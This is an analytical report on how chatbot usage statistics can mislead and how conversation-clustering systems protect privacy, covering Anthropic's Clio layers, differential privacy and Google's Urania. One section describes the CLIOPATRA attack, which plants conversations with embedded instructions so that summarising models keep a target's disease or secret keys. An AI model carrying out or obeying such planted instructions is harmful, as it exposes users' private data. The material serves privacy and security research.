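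People with delusions may be sincere and still produce misleading text. A man who believes that a chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission has no reason to hide the mission from it, and will probably describe it at length. A reader could recognise the problem, but someone playing a game might write the same sentences. In Karnam and colleagues' data, role-play made up 43.3% of companion use, more than any other topic, and mental health came second with 24.3%. The conversations most likely to reveal a delusion therefore also include many people who are pretending, so b is high even if people with delusions are honest.

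### The effect of being watched

People may censor themselves even when they want nothing forbidden. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring. Using Google Trends, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker later found that searches fell after the revelations for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects also fell. Looking up an article is legal, and neither Google nor Wikipedia had started to refuse such requests, so the fear of being watched apparently deterred people. These studies weaken the argument that searches are honest, but they also suggest a way to test it: an analyst could check whether sensitive terms change more than harmless ones after people learn about surveillance.

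Knowing they are being monitored can also change how people write. In Tech Policy Press's *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes a study in which some people who learned that someone was monitoring their social media posted less, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. If chatbot users reacted the same way, a classifier for emotional distress would detect less of it, even if people still raised the same subjects.

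Many users don't seem to know how exposed they are. Only 25% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that, of the assistants studied, only Google's Gemini prominently warned people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Some users may therefore be candid now only because they don't know who can read their conversations.

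Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested how people respond to privacy reminders. They gave ten computer science students everyday tasks on an imitation of ChatGPT, using invented material that contained names, addresses and other sensitive details. In the session without reminders, the students showed little concern for privacy. In the other, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. The students then protected more information, sometimes by editing it themselves. The study was very small, the students weren't handling their own data, and the panel made protection easy as well as reminding them of it. Most of the changes it offered would leave a conversation's topic intact.

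Reports to the police may deter people from confiding in a chatbot more than a privacy notice does. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who told Claude in September 2026 that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended another person's account over conversations about gun violence but didn't notify the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

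Both users had typed things alarming enough for a company to act, so even people with violent thoughts don't always hide them. But the publicity could make others more careful. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that no company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to contact the police, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. A novelist or a frightened patient therefore can't be sure what they can type without being reported. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that this uncertainty about confidentiality already makes people censor themselves.

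A good purpose may not reassure people who are wary of sharing their data. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and they were no more willing to accept sharing when the purpose was to study AI risks. Other wary people avoid chatbots altogether. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), adults who had never used chatbots were more likely to give data privacy as a major reason than fear of judgement, which fewer than one in five mentioned.

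A drop in candour can also leave the total unchanged. Suppose that 500 of every million users have a certain harmful purpose, that 40% of them reveal it, and that 0.05% of everyone else is matched to the category by mistake. The company counts about 700 people, of whom 200 are real cases. Then an arrest makes the news. Half of those who had been revealing their purpose stop, while curious people testing the chatbot raise the false-match rate to 0.06%. The company still counts about 700 people, but only 100 are real cases. A company could look for such a drop by comparing sensitive and harmless topics before and after a well-known arrest, as Marthews and Tucker did with searches, provided it could tell the testers from the real cases.

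### Planting conversations to change the results

Someone might also write conversations just to skew the statistics, such as a campaigner who wants a chatbot to look dangerous or a company that wants its product to look popular. Anthropic (2026) considered this when it let outside researchers study how people use Claude. It classed attempts to skew a study as a problem of research integrity rather than privacy, and judged them impractical for the same reasons as planting conversations to expose a particular user.

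Its reasons are fairly strong for a single study. Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would have to land in a random sample, resemble one another closely enough to form a cluster, include enough accounts and conversations to meet the minimum size, and get through automated and human review. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations in the period and Anthropic sampled 250,000, an attacker would need to plant about 40,000 to get 100 into the sample.

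Those 100 planted conversations would make no visible difference to the count for coding, but they would double the count for a new harm if the sample contained 100 genuine conversations about it. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because it reduces planted and genuine conversations in the same proportion. The categories most useful for early warning are therefore the easiest to distort, as with rare search terms.

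Secrecy also works less well for regular statistics. OpenAI samples ChatGPT messages every month and publishes its categories, so an attacker would already know the period and what was being measured. Shifting a category as large as writing would take a great many messages, but a monthly count of some rare form of abuse would be an easier target, particularly if journalists or bettors started to follow it. The company could make it harder to plant messages by counting accounts instead of messages and by looking for groups of new accounts with similar wording. But paid crowds overcame a similar defence in search, and an operator with a language model could easily vary the wording.

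## Whose conversations are counted

Researchers who use Google Trends can study most of a country's searches through one company. Wu and Brynjolfsson cite Google's share of the world's searches as 66.7% in December 2012, and Moon and Barlev now put it above 90%. No chatbot has a share that large, and each chatbot company publishes figures only about its own users.

Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, estimated that ChatGPT received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%. These estimates leave out phone apps, as 林 (2026) explains in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, and many people use Gemini on Android phones. Sensor Tower, which does track apps, put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May. In June, Hale (2026) reported the drop in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, but Fortune (2026) had already given a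 share of 45.3% in February, using data from another company, Apptopia.

User numbers are no easier to compare, because OpenAI prefers weekly figures, while Google counts anyone who opened the Gemini app at least once in a month and leaves out people who use Gemini only inside Search, Gmail or Docs. The Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Adding the companies' totals would also count many people twice. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a British survey, only 43 of 906 regular users said they used just one chatbot.

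People also use different chatbots for different things. OpenAI's 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an Anthropic study of Claude. The paper attributes the gap partly to different users and partly to Anthropic having looked only at conversations that might involve a work task. Still, a new way of using AI to write malicious code could be fairly visible on Claude but barely noticeable on ChatGPT.

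A provider's growth can look like growth in a harm. Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. If total visits to chatbots had stayed the same, and one conversation in 10,000 on every service had involved fraud throughout that year, Anthropic would have seen five times as many cases because people had switched from other chatbots.

### Searches that have moved to chatbots

Google Trends is also losing some of its coverage. Fry told his interviewer that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of the volume of Google's. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. A sound comparison may not be possible. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes a regular report on AI usage that no longer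 compares the two because the comparison has become unreliable.

The effect on Trends depends on whether people have stopped asking Google these questions or now ask in both places. OpenAI's 2025 paper calls information-seeking on ChatGPT "a very close substitute for web search". Jarboe (2026) uses Similarweb's data to argue the opposite in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*. If Jarboe is right, Trends still records most of what it used to.

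If people have left Google for chatbots, the effect on Trends depends on what they used to search for. Trends reports each topic's share of all searches, so if every topic lost a tenth of its searches, the graphs would stay the same. But suppose a region makes 10 million searches a week, including 100,000 about symptoms and 100,000 for shops' opening hours. Half of the symptom searches move to chatbots, along with a tenth of all other searches except those for opening hours, which all stay. That leaves 8.97 million searches. The share for symptoms drops by 44% and the share for opening hours rises by 11%, even though the amounts of illness and shopping haven't changed.

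The people who still search may be different too. Users under 26 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages that OpenAI could attribute to adults. If young people are moving their health questions to chatbots faster than older people are, Google's remaining health searches increasingly come from older people. An old benchmark, such as the relation between searches and illness in 2019, would no longer apply.

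### People missing from the published figures

Chatbot companies leave many conversations out of their statistics, mostly for understandable reasons.

| Who is missing | From which figures | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | OpenAI's consumer figures, Anthropic's 2024 study and its 2026 pilot with outside researchers | The studies are about individuals |
| Software that uses a model through an API | The same | The same |
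| Customers with "zero retention" agreements | Anthropic's 2024 study and its safety analyses | Anthropic has agreed not to keep their data |
| People who opted out of having their chats train models | OpenAI's 2025 paper and Signals | Privacy |
| Claude Code users who had not opted in | The coding sample in Anthropic's pilot | Privacy |
| People who give their age as under 18 | OpenAI's 2025 paper and Signals | Protection of minors |
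| People not logged in | OpenAI's 2025 paper | OpenAI lacked their messages for part of the period |
| Banned accounts | OpenAI's 2025 paper | Not given |
| People running open-weight models themselves | All of them | No company receives the text |

Business and API customers are a large group. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts the API at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. That share shows how much of the company's activity takes place outside its own chat service, though revenue isn't the same as conversations. A small firm could build a companion for lonely people on top of Claude, and its customers would not appear in statistics about Claude.ai, however attached to it they became. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) similarly warns that the company's consumer figures understate use at work and in education.

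Anthropic's June 2026 economic report includes monthly results for the API alongside those for chat, but only for customers who buy access from Anthropic directly. PPC Land explains that people can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which the economic reports treat as separate. Anthropic's safety staff see somewhat more than the public does, because they also run their analyses on part of the direct API traffic, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

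Privacy settings remove people from usage data who are probably warier than most. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six American developers and found that all of them train on consumers' chats by default, so users have to opt out. Anthropic keeps the chats of those who do for 30 days, and everyone else's for five years. If it discovered a new harm and searched the past year's conversations to see when it had started, it would find almost nothing from the people who had opted out.

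Leaving out minors could hide a harm altogether. If a 14-year-old gives ChatGPT her real age, none of her messages can enter OpenAI's sample, but if she claims to be 19, they can enter it as an adult's. A problem that mainly affected teenagers would show up only in the messages of those who had lied about their age, and nobody would know they were teenagers. Anthropic accepts only adults but doesn't require users to prove their age when they sign up.

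Removing banned accounts makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but in a study of misuse it would discard many of the clearest cases. It could also create a false trend. Suppose a different 100 accounts run scams each month, and every month the company bans a fifth of those it hasn't yet caught. If it then samples the past year at once, only about 7 of the scam accounts from a year ago are still open, compared with 80 of those from last month. A chart would show scams increasing more than tenfold, even though the same number of accounts ran scams each month.

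### When people with something to hide leave

The company chooses most of these exclusions, but users can also exclude themselves by switching to a model that nobody monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where its developer never sees what they type. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best commercial ones, so someone who switches may not lose much capability.

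In the earlier example, a man with a forbidden purpose got a value of 1 from an honest request and 6.3 from a disguised one. If a downloaded model gives him answers worth 8, and he can ask openly with no risk of refusal or penalty, he is better off switching to it. The gardener asking about yellow tomato leaves has no such reason to switch. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so the people who switch are likely to be organised and competent. A casual fraudster may instead try another commercial chatbot, and he already uses one if he resembles the regular users in the British survey.

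This is worse than ordinary bias, because whether the company counts someone depends on the very thing it is trying to measure. The expression rate in the earlier formula can be split in two:

a = c × m

Here c is the share of people with a harmful purpose who use a service that the figures cover, and m is the share of those users whose text ends up in the right category. Users who stay and disguise their purpose lower m, and users who leave lower c. A company can learn something about m by testing its classifier, but not c from its own data, because c depends on people it doesn't see.

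Suppose Provider A publishes a count of people using its chatbot for fraud, and starts banning them more aggressively after the first year. For simplicity, assume each fraudster uses only one service.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Provider B | 300 | 500 | +67% |
| Open-weight models | 200 | 900 | +350% |
| Total | 1,500 | 2,000 | +33% |

Provider A could truthfully announce that fraud on its service had fallen by 40% in a year when fraud overall rose by a third, because its share of all fraud, c, fell from 67% to 30%. The ban may still have been worthwhile, since it inconvenienced fraudsters and may have stopped a few. But Provider A can't tell from the count how many stopped and how many moved to other services, because both groups disappear from its records in the same way.

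Harms to users probably cause less movement of this kind. Someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot is often attached to that particular one and has little reason to think she is breaking a rule. If she is missing from the data, it is more likely because she uses a companion app built on an API.

### Counting conversations and counting people

Even among the people a company includes, some influence the figures far more than others. The 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their histories for the 2026 study *How People Use ChatGPT* had an average of 162 conversations each, but the median was 60. A quarter of them had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. The busiest quarter therefore had at least 58% of all the conversations.

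Counting conversations instead of users can reverse the apparent importance of two harms. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 990 have 10 conversations a month and 10 have 1,000. The ten heavy users account for just over half of the 19,900 conversations. Two of them produce only spam, while 50 of the ordinary users each have two conversations in which the chatbot encourages a delusion.

| | People | Share of people | Conversations | Share of conversations |
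|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 10.1% |
| Delusions | 50 | 5.0% | 100 | 0.5% |

Spam is 20 times as common as delusions when counted by conversations, but delusions are 25 times as common as spam when counted by people. Both counts are correct, and for spam the number of messages may well matter more than the number of spammers. But if one spammer closes his account, the number of spam conversations halves, and an analyst who saw only conversations might attribute the drop to a new safety measure.

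OpenAI has used several sampling methods. Its 2025 paper used one sample in which heavy users counted for more, and another with no more than six messages from each person. Signals samples individual messages, while the paper's main sample has one message from each selected conversation. OpenAI notes that this difference leads to somewhat different shares.

Limiting the number of messages sampled per person stops heavy users from dominating the data, but it can hide what they do. If a man sends 1,000 messages and 20 of them concern his belief that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission, a random sample of six has only about an 11% chance of including any of those 20. A company with access to whole histories could instead search all of his messages and count him once if it found any. It would still be counting accounts rather than people, so it might count him twice if he had two accounts.

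Whether a study counts people or messages also affects what it shows about who uses chatbots. In the British survey, 35.7% of the 3,270 people screened used a chatbot at least weekly, and regular use was most common among those aged 34 to 55. OpenAI found that people under 26 send nearly half of adults' messages to ChatGPT. Both findings may be right, because the survey counted British users of any chatbot, while OpenAI counted ChatGPT messages worldwide, and young people may send more messages each.

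The mix of users has changed quickly as well. About 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine first names in the months after its launch, and 48% did by June 2025. The British survey still found that more men than women were regular users. OpenAI also found that use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries, and that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely than others to use ChatGPT for work. Shifts in the mix of users could change a count even if each kind of person behaved as before. When the share of work-related messages fell, OpenAI checked for this by tracking groups of people who had joined at the same time. Most of the fall came from changes within those groups, and less of it from new users.

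### Public collections of conversations

Outsiders who can't get company data often turn to WildChat. Its creators offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to collect users' conversations anonymously. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, the extended version covers April 2023 to July 2025. These users are unlikely to be typical. They know strangers will read what they write, and many may have wanted a model they would otherwise have had to pay for.

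Tamkin and colleagues compared WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, with Claude's traffic. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three. But WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what a model could or would do. According to the four-country study, such collections lean towards technical users, while Anthropic says that they lean towards casual use. Both could be right, since programmers might try out a free chatbot with casual requests.

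WildChat is particularly unsuitable for measuring harm for two reasons. The standard public release leaves out conversations that an automatic filter flagged as toxic, so some of the most relevant ones are missing. The full collection also averages fewer than two conversations per user (about 4.8 million from 2.6 million users), although some of those "users" may be the same person on a different connection. By contrast, the 300 people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues had about 460 conversations each. Someone's growing dependence over six months could show up in a donated history, but almost never in WildChat.

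### Correcting for the missing people

Pollsters have a standard remedy for unrepresentative samples, which is to give more weight to the groups they have too few of:

corrected rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × rate among its counted members)

Suppose that people under 26 are half of a chatbot's users but 15% of the population, and that 2% of young users and 0.4% of older users ask about unmanageable debt. Weighting each group by its share of the population lowers the overall rate from 1.2% to 0.64%. This correction works if the young people who use the chatbot have about as much trouble with debt as those who don't. It also requires knowing the users' demographics, and OpenAI has to infer gender from first names.

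Reweighting can't correct a sample when involvement in the harm affects who stays in it. Fraudsters who stay on a monitored service differ from those who leave in ways that age, sex and country don't capture. If every fraudster in a group has left, the measured fraud rate for that group is zero, whatever weight the analyst applies.

Donated histories have a similar limit. They can include conversations that a company would have excluded, such as those of people who opted out of training, and researchers can read them in full. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the four-country study recruited people who do small paid tasks online, two-thirds of them men. Few criminals would share their chat history with researchers for a small fee. Donations are more promising for studying dependence, because lonely people have less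 to fear from sharing their chats than fraudsters do, though the most distressed people may be the least likely to take part.

Surveys can reach people who have switched to a downloaded model. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying people about the effects of AI on their work, but a survey aimed at a company's own customers misses those who have left. A survey of the general public could estimate how many people use open-weight models, which would give some idea of how much activity the published figures miss. It would be much worse at finding out who uses them for fraud, because people misreport behavior that reflects badly on them, as Denver residents did when they exaggerated their gifts to charity. Asking people whether they have been defrauded avoids that problem, because victims have less to hide. Their answers would cover fraud from every source, but few victims can tell whether a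 chatbot wrote the letter that fooled them.

Pooling statistics across companies is the only one of these remedies that directly accounts for people who move from one provider to another. If Providers A and B in the example had combined their figures, the count would have fallen 15%, from 1,300 to 1,100. That is closer to the truth than Provider A's 40% fall, but it is still a fall when the true number rose, because most of the growth was in models that neither company runs. Pooling would be more useful for harms whose victims stay on commercial services. The companies would first need to agree on what to count, and they don't yet define even automation the same way.

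Combined totals would also miss misuse split between services, a weakness that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge in Clio. A fraudster could ask one chatbot which charities are popular with pensioners and another to write a fundraising letter, and each company would record a request that looked innocent. To connect the requests, the companies would have to work out which accounts belong to the same person, which would require sharing far more about their users than a table of totals reveals.

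## Protecting the people whose conversations are counted

Linking a person's requests can reveal misuse, but it can also identify the person. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to study. It had replaced each customer's name with a number, but that number linked all of the customer's searches over three months. Two reporters at The New York Times saw that customer 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They used the searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers.

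Arnold's searches also included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". She told the reporters that she often looked up illnesses for friends, so a stranger could have identified her correctly and still been wrong about her health. AOL withdrew the files within days, but other people had already copied them.

Google was more careful in September 2020, when it published a dataset of symptom searches to help researchers follow the Covid-19 pandemic. The dataset shows how popular searches for more than 400 symptoms and conditions were in each region, some as small as a US county. It contains no individual's searches, and Google added random noise to the figures so that readers couldn't tell with any confidence whether a particular person had searched for, say, loss of smell.

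The published chatbot statistics avoid AOL's mistake because they don't list any one user's messages. But unlike Google's dataset, some of them include text that a model wrote after reading what people had typed.

### Why a description can reveal more than a count

A model's description of a set of conversations can reveal more about one person than a count can. Suppose a company publishes the number of conversations that mention kidney disease. One more conversation raises the count from 59 to 60 but publishes none of the user's words, because the term "kidney disease" comes from the company's own list. If a model instead reads the 60 conversations and describes them, one might be from a dentist in a small town who is hiding her diagnosis from her business partner. The description could then mention dentists, small towns or business partners, and those details could point to her.

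Counts aren't always safe either. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations that a classifier sorted by user frustration. If the company reports that 70% were "low" and 29% "medium", readers can work out that one was "high", even if the company withheld that category for being too small. But they learn nothing else about that conversation. A description can include details that nobody thought to create a category for, and these might identify a person as well as reveal a new harm.

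Private details can get into the final text even if the conversations are hidden from the model that writes it. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) explains that they can get in through the clusters that form, the clusters' names or the examples the model sees, because one distinctive record can affect any of these.

### The four layers in Anthropic Insights

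Tamkin and colleagues thought that such rich descriptions made a mathematical guarantee of privacy difficult, so they relied on four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information.
2. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
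4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains some.

They defined private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. (Anthropic's safety investigations skip some of these layers, because their purpose is to find particular accounts.)

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 conversations and had a model rate the text at each stage. A score of 1 meant the text could identify an individual, and 5 meant it had no identifying details. They considered a score of 3 acceptable, though such text might narrow the author down to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The rating model had correctly rated about 98% of 1,237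 test examples, roughly half of which were harmless descriptions with invented private details added.

This is good evidence that the layers work on ordinary conversations, but it can't rule out rare failures. If the 5,000 conversations formed 100 clusters and no cluster leaked anything, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of clusters.

The layers may also fail together. The summaries removed about 85% of the private material. If each of the three model-based layers independently missed 15%, only about 3 private details in 1,000 would get past all three. But as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, a detail that one model doesn't recognise as private may get past the others for the same reason. The test also didn't include deliberate attempts to make the layers fail.

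### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack designed to defeat all the layers at once. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person has discussed with a chatbot. He already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend or social media. He also knows which models the system uses, the minimum cluster size and a list of possible diseases, and he can read the published descriptions.

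The attacker uses a few accounts to plant conversations that resemble the target's, so that the system will group them together. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make the summarising and describing models keep details they should remove. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49. The system then discards the cluster unless another conversation joins it, and if that conversation is the target's, the description may name the disease. The minimum size is supposed to hide each person's conversation among many other people's, but the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations in this cluster.

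Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Anthropic's system that they built from its published description. They ran the copy on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat plus one invented medical conversation, which was the target. They repeated this for 100 targets, with four families of models. The headline result came from a version of the attack in which the attacker knew one symptom and named a disease only when a description clearly matched the target.

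| Models in the copy | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | How often he was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% is therefore the result for Qwen, and the figure for Claude, the family that Anthropic uses, was 17%. Someone who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right about 22% of the time, but wouldn't have known which guesses to trust. Even 17% is serious because the attacker can be nearly certain.

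The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets in datasets of 1,000 conversations, 8% in datasets of 10,000 and 2% in datasets of 100,000. In larger datasets, the planted conversations were less likely to be in the same cluster as the target's.

Some layers did very little. The Claude model that wrote the summaries left the disease in 49% of them, although it had instructions to remove identifying information. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues ran the final auditing model on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted the right disease, and it rejected none. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, and its stated reasons were that age and gender are common facts and that the descriptions contained no names. But someone who already knows that a certain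 47-year-old man has trouble breathing can recognise him in a description without his name, even if a stranger probably couldn't.

Annamalai and colleagues also made a version that disguised the disease in a seemingly unrelated description, so that human reviewers would be less likely to notice it. With the Claude models, this worked about as often as the undisguised version. A variant aimed at programmers extracted secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented coding conversations.

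They think that systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could have similar weaknesses, but they didn't test the attacks on them. OpenAI's system should be harder to exploit, since it assigns fixed labels and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. An attacker could still supply 99 of those users, but he couldn't make the system write a sentence about the remaining one.

### Anthropic's reply and the Imperial audit

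Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. By their account, the company questioned whether it was feasible but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to the system.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an audit by the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit (with an offer of more), and the clusters Anthropic was about to release from its studies with outside researchers. Anthropic asked them to act as a "motivated intruder", a standard from British data protection guidance. Such an intruder is competent, can use any public source and, in Anthropic's version, has the most capable AI models. The auditors couldn't identify any user.

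The audit supports Anthropic's claim about people who only read the published clusters. It provides little evidence about people who plant conversations, because the clusters already existed when the auditors started work. Anthropic addressed planting with an argument rather than an audit, and concluded, for the reasons described earlier, that the difficulty was "far out of proportion to the reward".

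Random sampling makes its argument stronger than the tests on the copy suggest. In the earlier example, Anthropic sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations, so any one conversation had a 1-in-400 chance of being in the sample, however many others the attacker planted. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as in the largest test, the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 20,000. But for someone who had 50 conversations about an illness, the chance that at least one was in the sample rises to about 12%.

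The copy discarded clusters with too few conversations, but Anthropic's system also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would need more accounts. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still get past any minimum by supplying all but one of a cluster's members.

Annamalai and colleagues answered that the audit had left out the most worrying attacker. Outside researchers now help to design studies, and a dishonest one, or an acquaintance, could use inside knowledge to plant conversations. Anthropic's document considers planted conversations and malicious researchers, but it rejects the two risks separately. Researchers never run the system themselves, but one who also planted conversations would know the study's questions, unlike an outsider. If the study compared usage before and after a model's release,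 as METR's did, the researcher might also guess the dates.

The two sides disagree partly about what a privacy test is for. Anthropic asks whether an attack is likely enough to worry about. Annamalai and colleagues think audits should assume a stronger attacker than anyone expects, because protection that depends on an attack being impractical can disappear when the attack becomes easier. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic chose its auditors and wrote the threat model they used, and Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, a competing system. On current evidence, the risk to a typical Claude user from published clusters looks very small, but nobody can put a firm upper limit on it.

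### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit. It requires the company to add enough randomness that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. Formally, a procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for it to fail. When δ is zero and epsilon is 0.1, including a person's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 times at an epsilon of 10, which is too high to guarantee much.

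Suppose the company wants to publish how many conversations are about gambling debts, and the true count is 120 with the man's conversation and 119 without it. For an epsilon of 1, the company can add random noise that typically changes the count by about 1. For an epsilon of 0.1, the noise has to be about ten times as large. If a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that the man's conversation was in the count, a figure published with an epsilon of 1 could raise that estimate to at most 23%. A figure published with an epsilon of 10 could in principle make the neighbour almost certain.

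The limit holds no matter what the neighbour already knows or what other records are in the data, including any he planted. It also covers anything that anyone later calculates or writes from the noisy results alone. But each new release of results from the same conversations weakens the guarantee. If a company publishes two sets of results, each with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for the pair is an epsilon of 2.

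### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, showed how to produce cluster descriptions with this guarantee. Urania, developed at Google, starts like Anthropic's system by summarising conversations and converting the summaries into numerical vectors. It then finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small.

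To describe a cluster of conversations, a model reads a sample of them and picks up to five keywords for each from a list of about 200. The limit of five restricts how much one conversation can change the keyword counts. Urania adds noise to these counts and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the description without seeing any conversations or summaries. If "dentist" isn't on the list, what the dentist typed can't cause a description to mention her.

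The keyword list itself could reveal something about people if it came straight from their conversations. Liu and colleagues therefore tested lists made from public data and lists limited to words that appeared in enough conversations, again with noise added. The system's total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for its separate stages.

They then compared Urania with a simplified copy of Anthropic's system on LMSYS-Chat-1M, measuring how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The total epsilon in the table includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

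| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Using only keywords lost about 9% of the topics, and the noise caused the rest of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the weakest private setting to about 300 in the strongest. Many of the noisy centres ended up far from any conversations. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of topic had disappeared, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for a rare harm.

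Urania's descriptions were also vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the system without privacy noise put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared the two systems' descriptions still chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model favored broader descriptions and that people might notice the missing detail. When a model scored the descriptions separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so neither summarized individual conversations well.

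Urania resisted the attack with planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version they had made deliberately vulnerable by using the list of diseases as its keyword list. When the attacker named a disease, he was right only 15–51% of the time with an epsilon of 25, depending on the models, and 58–100% of the time with an epsilon of 50. Both values are too large to give a useful formal guarantee, so the noise protected people better in this test than the guarantee alone would suggest, though a different attack might do better.

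Google later used Urania for its study of image generation and got clusters as specific as "Polaroid-Style Photos with White Curtain Background", even though Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total epsilon of at most 0.04. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference from the earlier tests. A given epsilon requires about the same amount of noise whether a count is 100 or 100,000, so the noise hardly affects the larger count. Secret random sampling also helps, because an attacker can't be sure that a person's conversation was in the sample. If a company samples one conversation in 100 and analyses the sample with an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for the full set of conversations is only about 0.017.

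Because of this protection, nobody could check the model's labels against the conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as showing directions and rankings rather than exact amounts.

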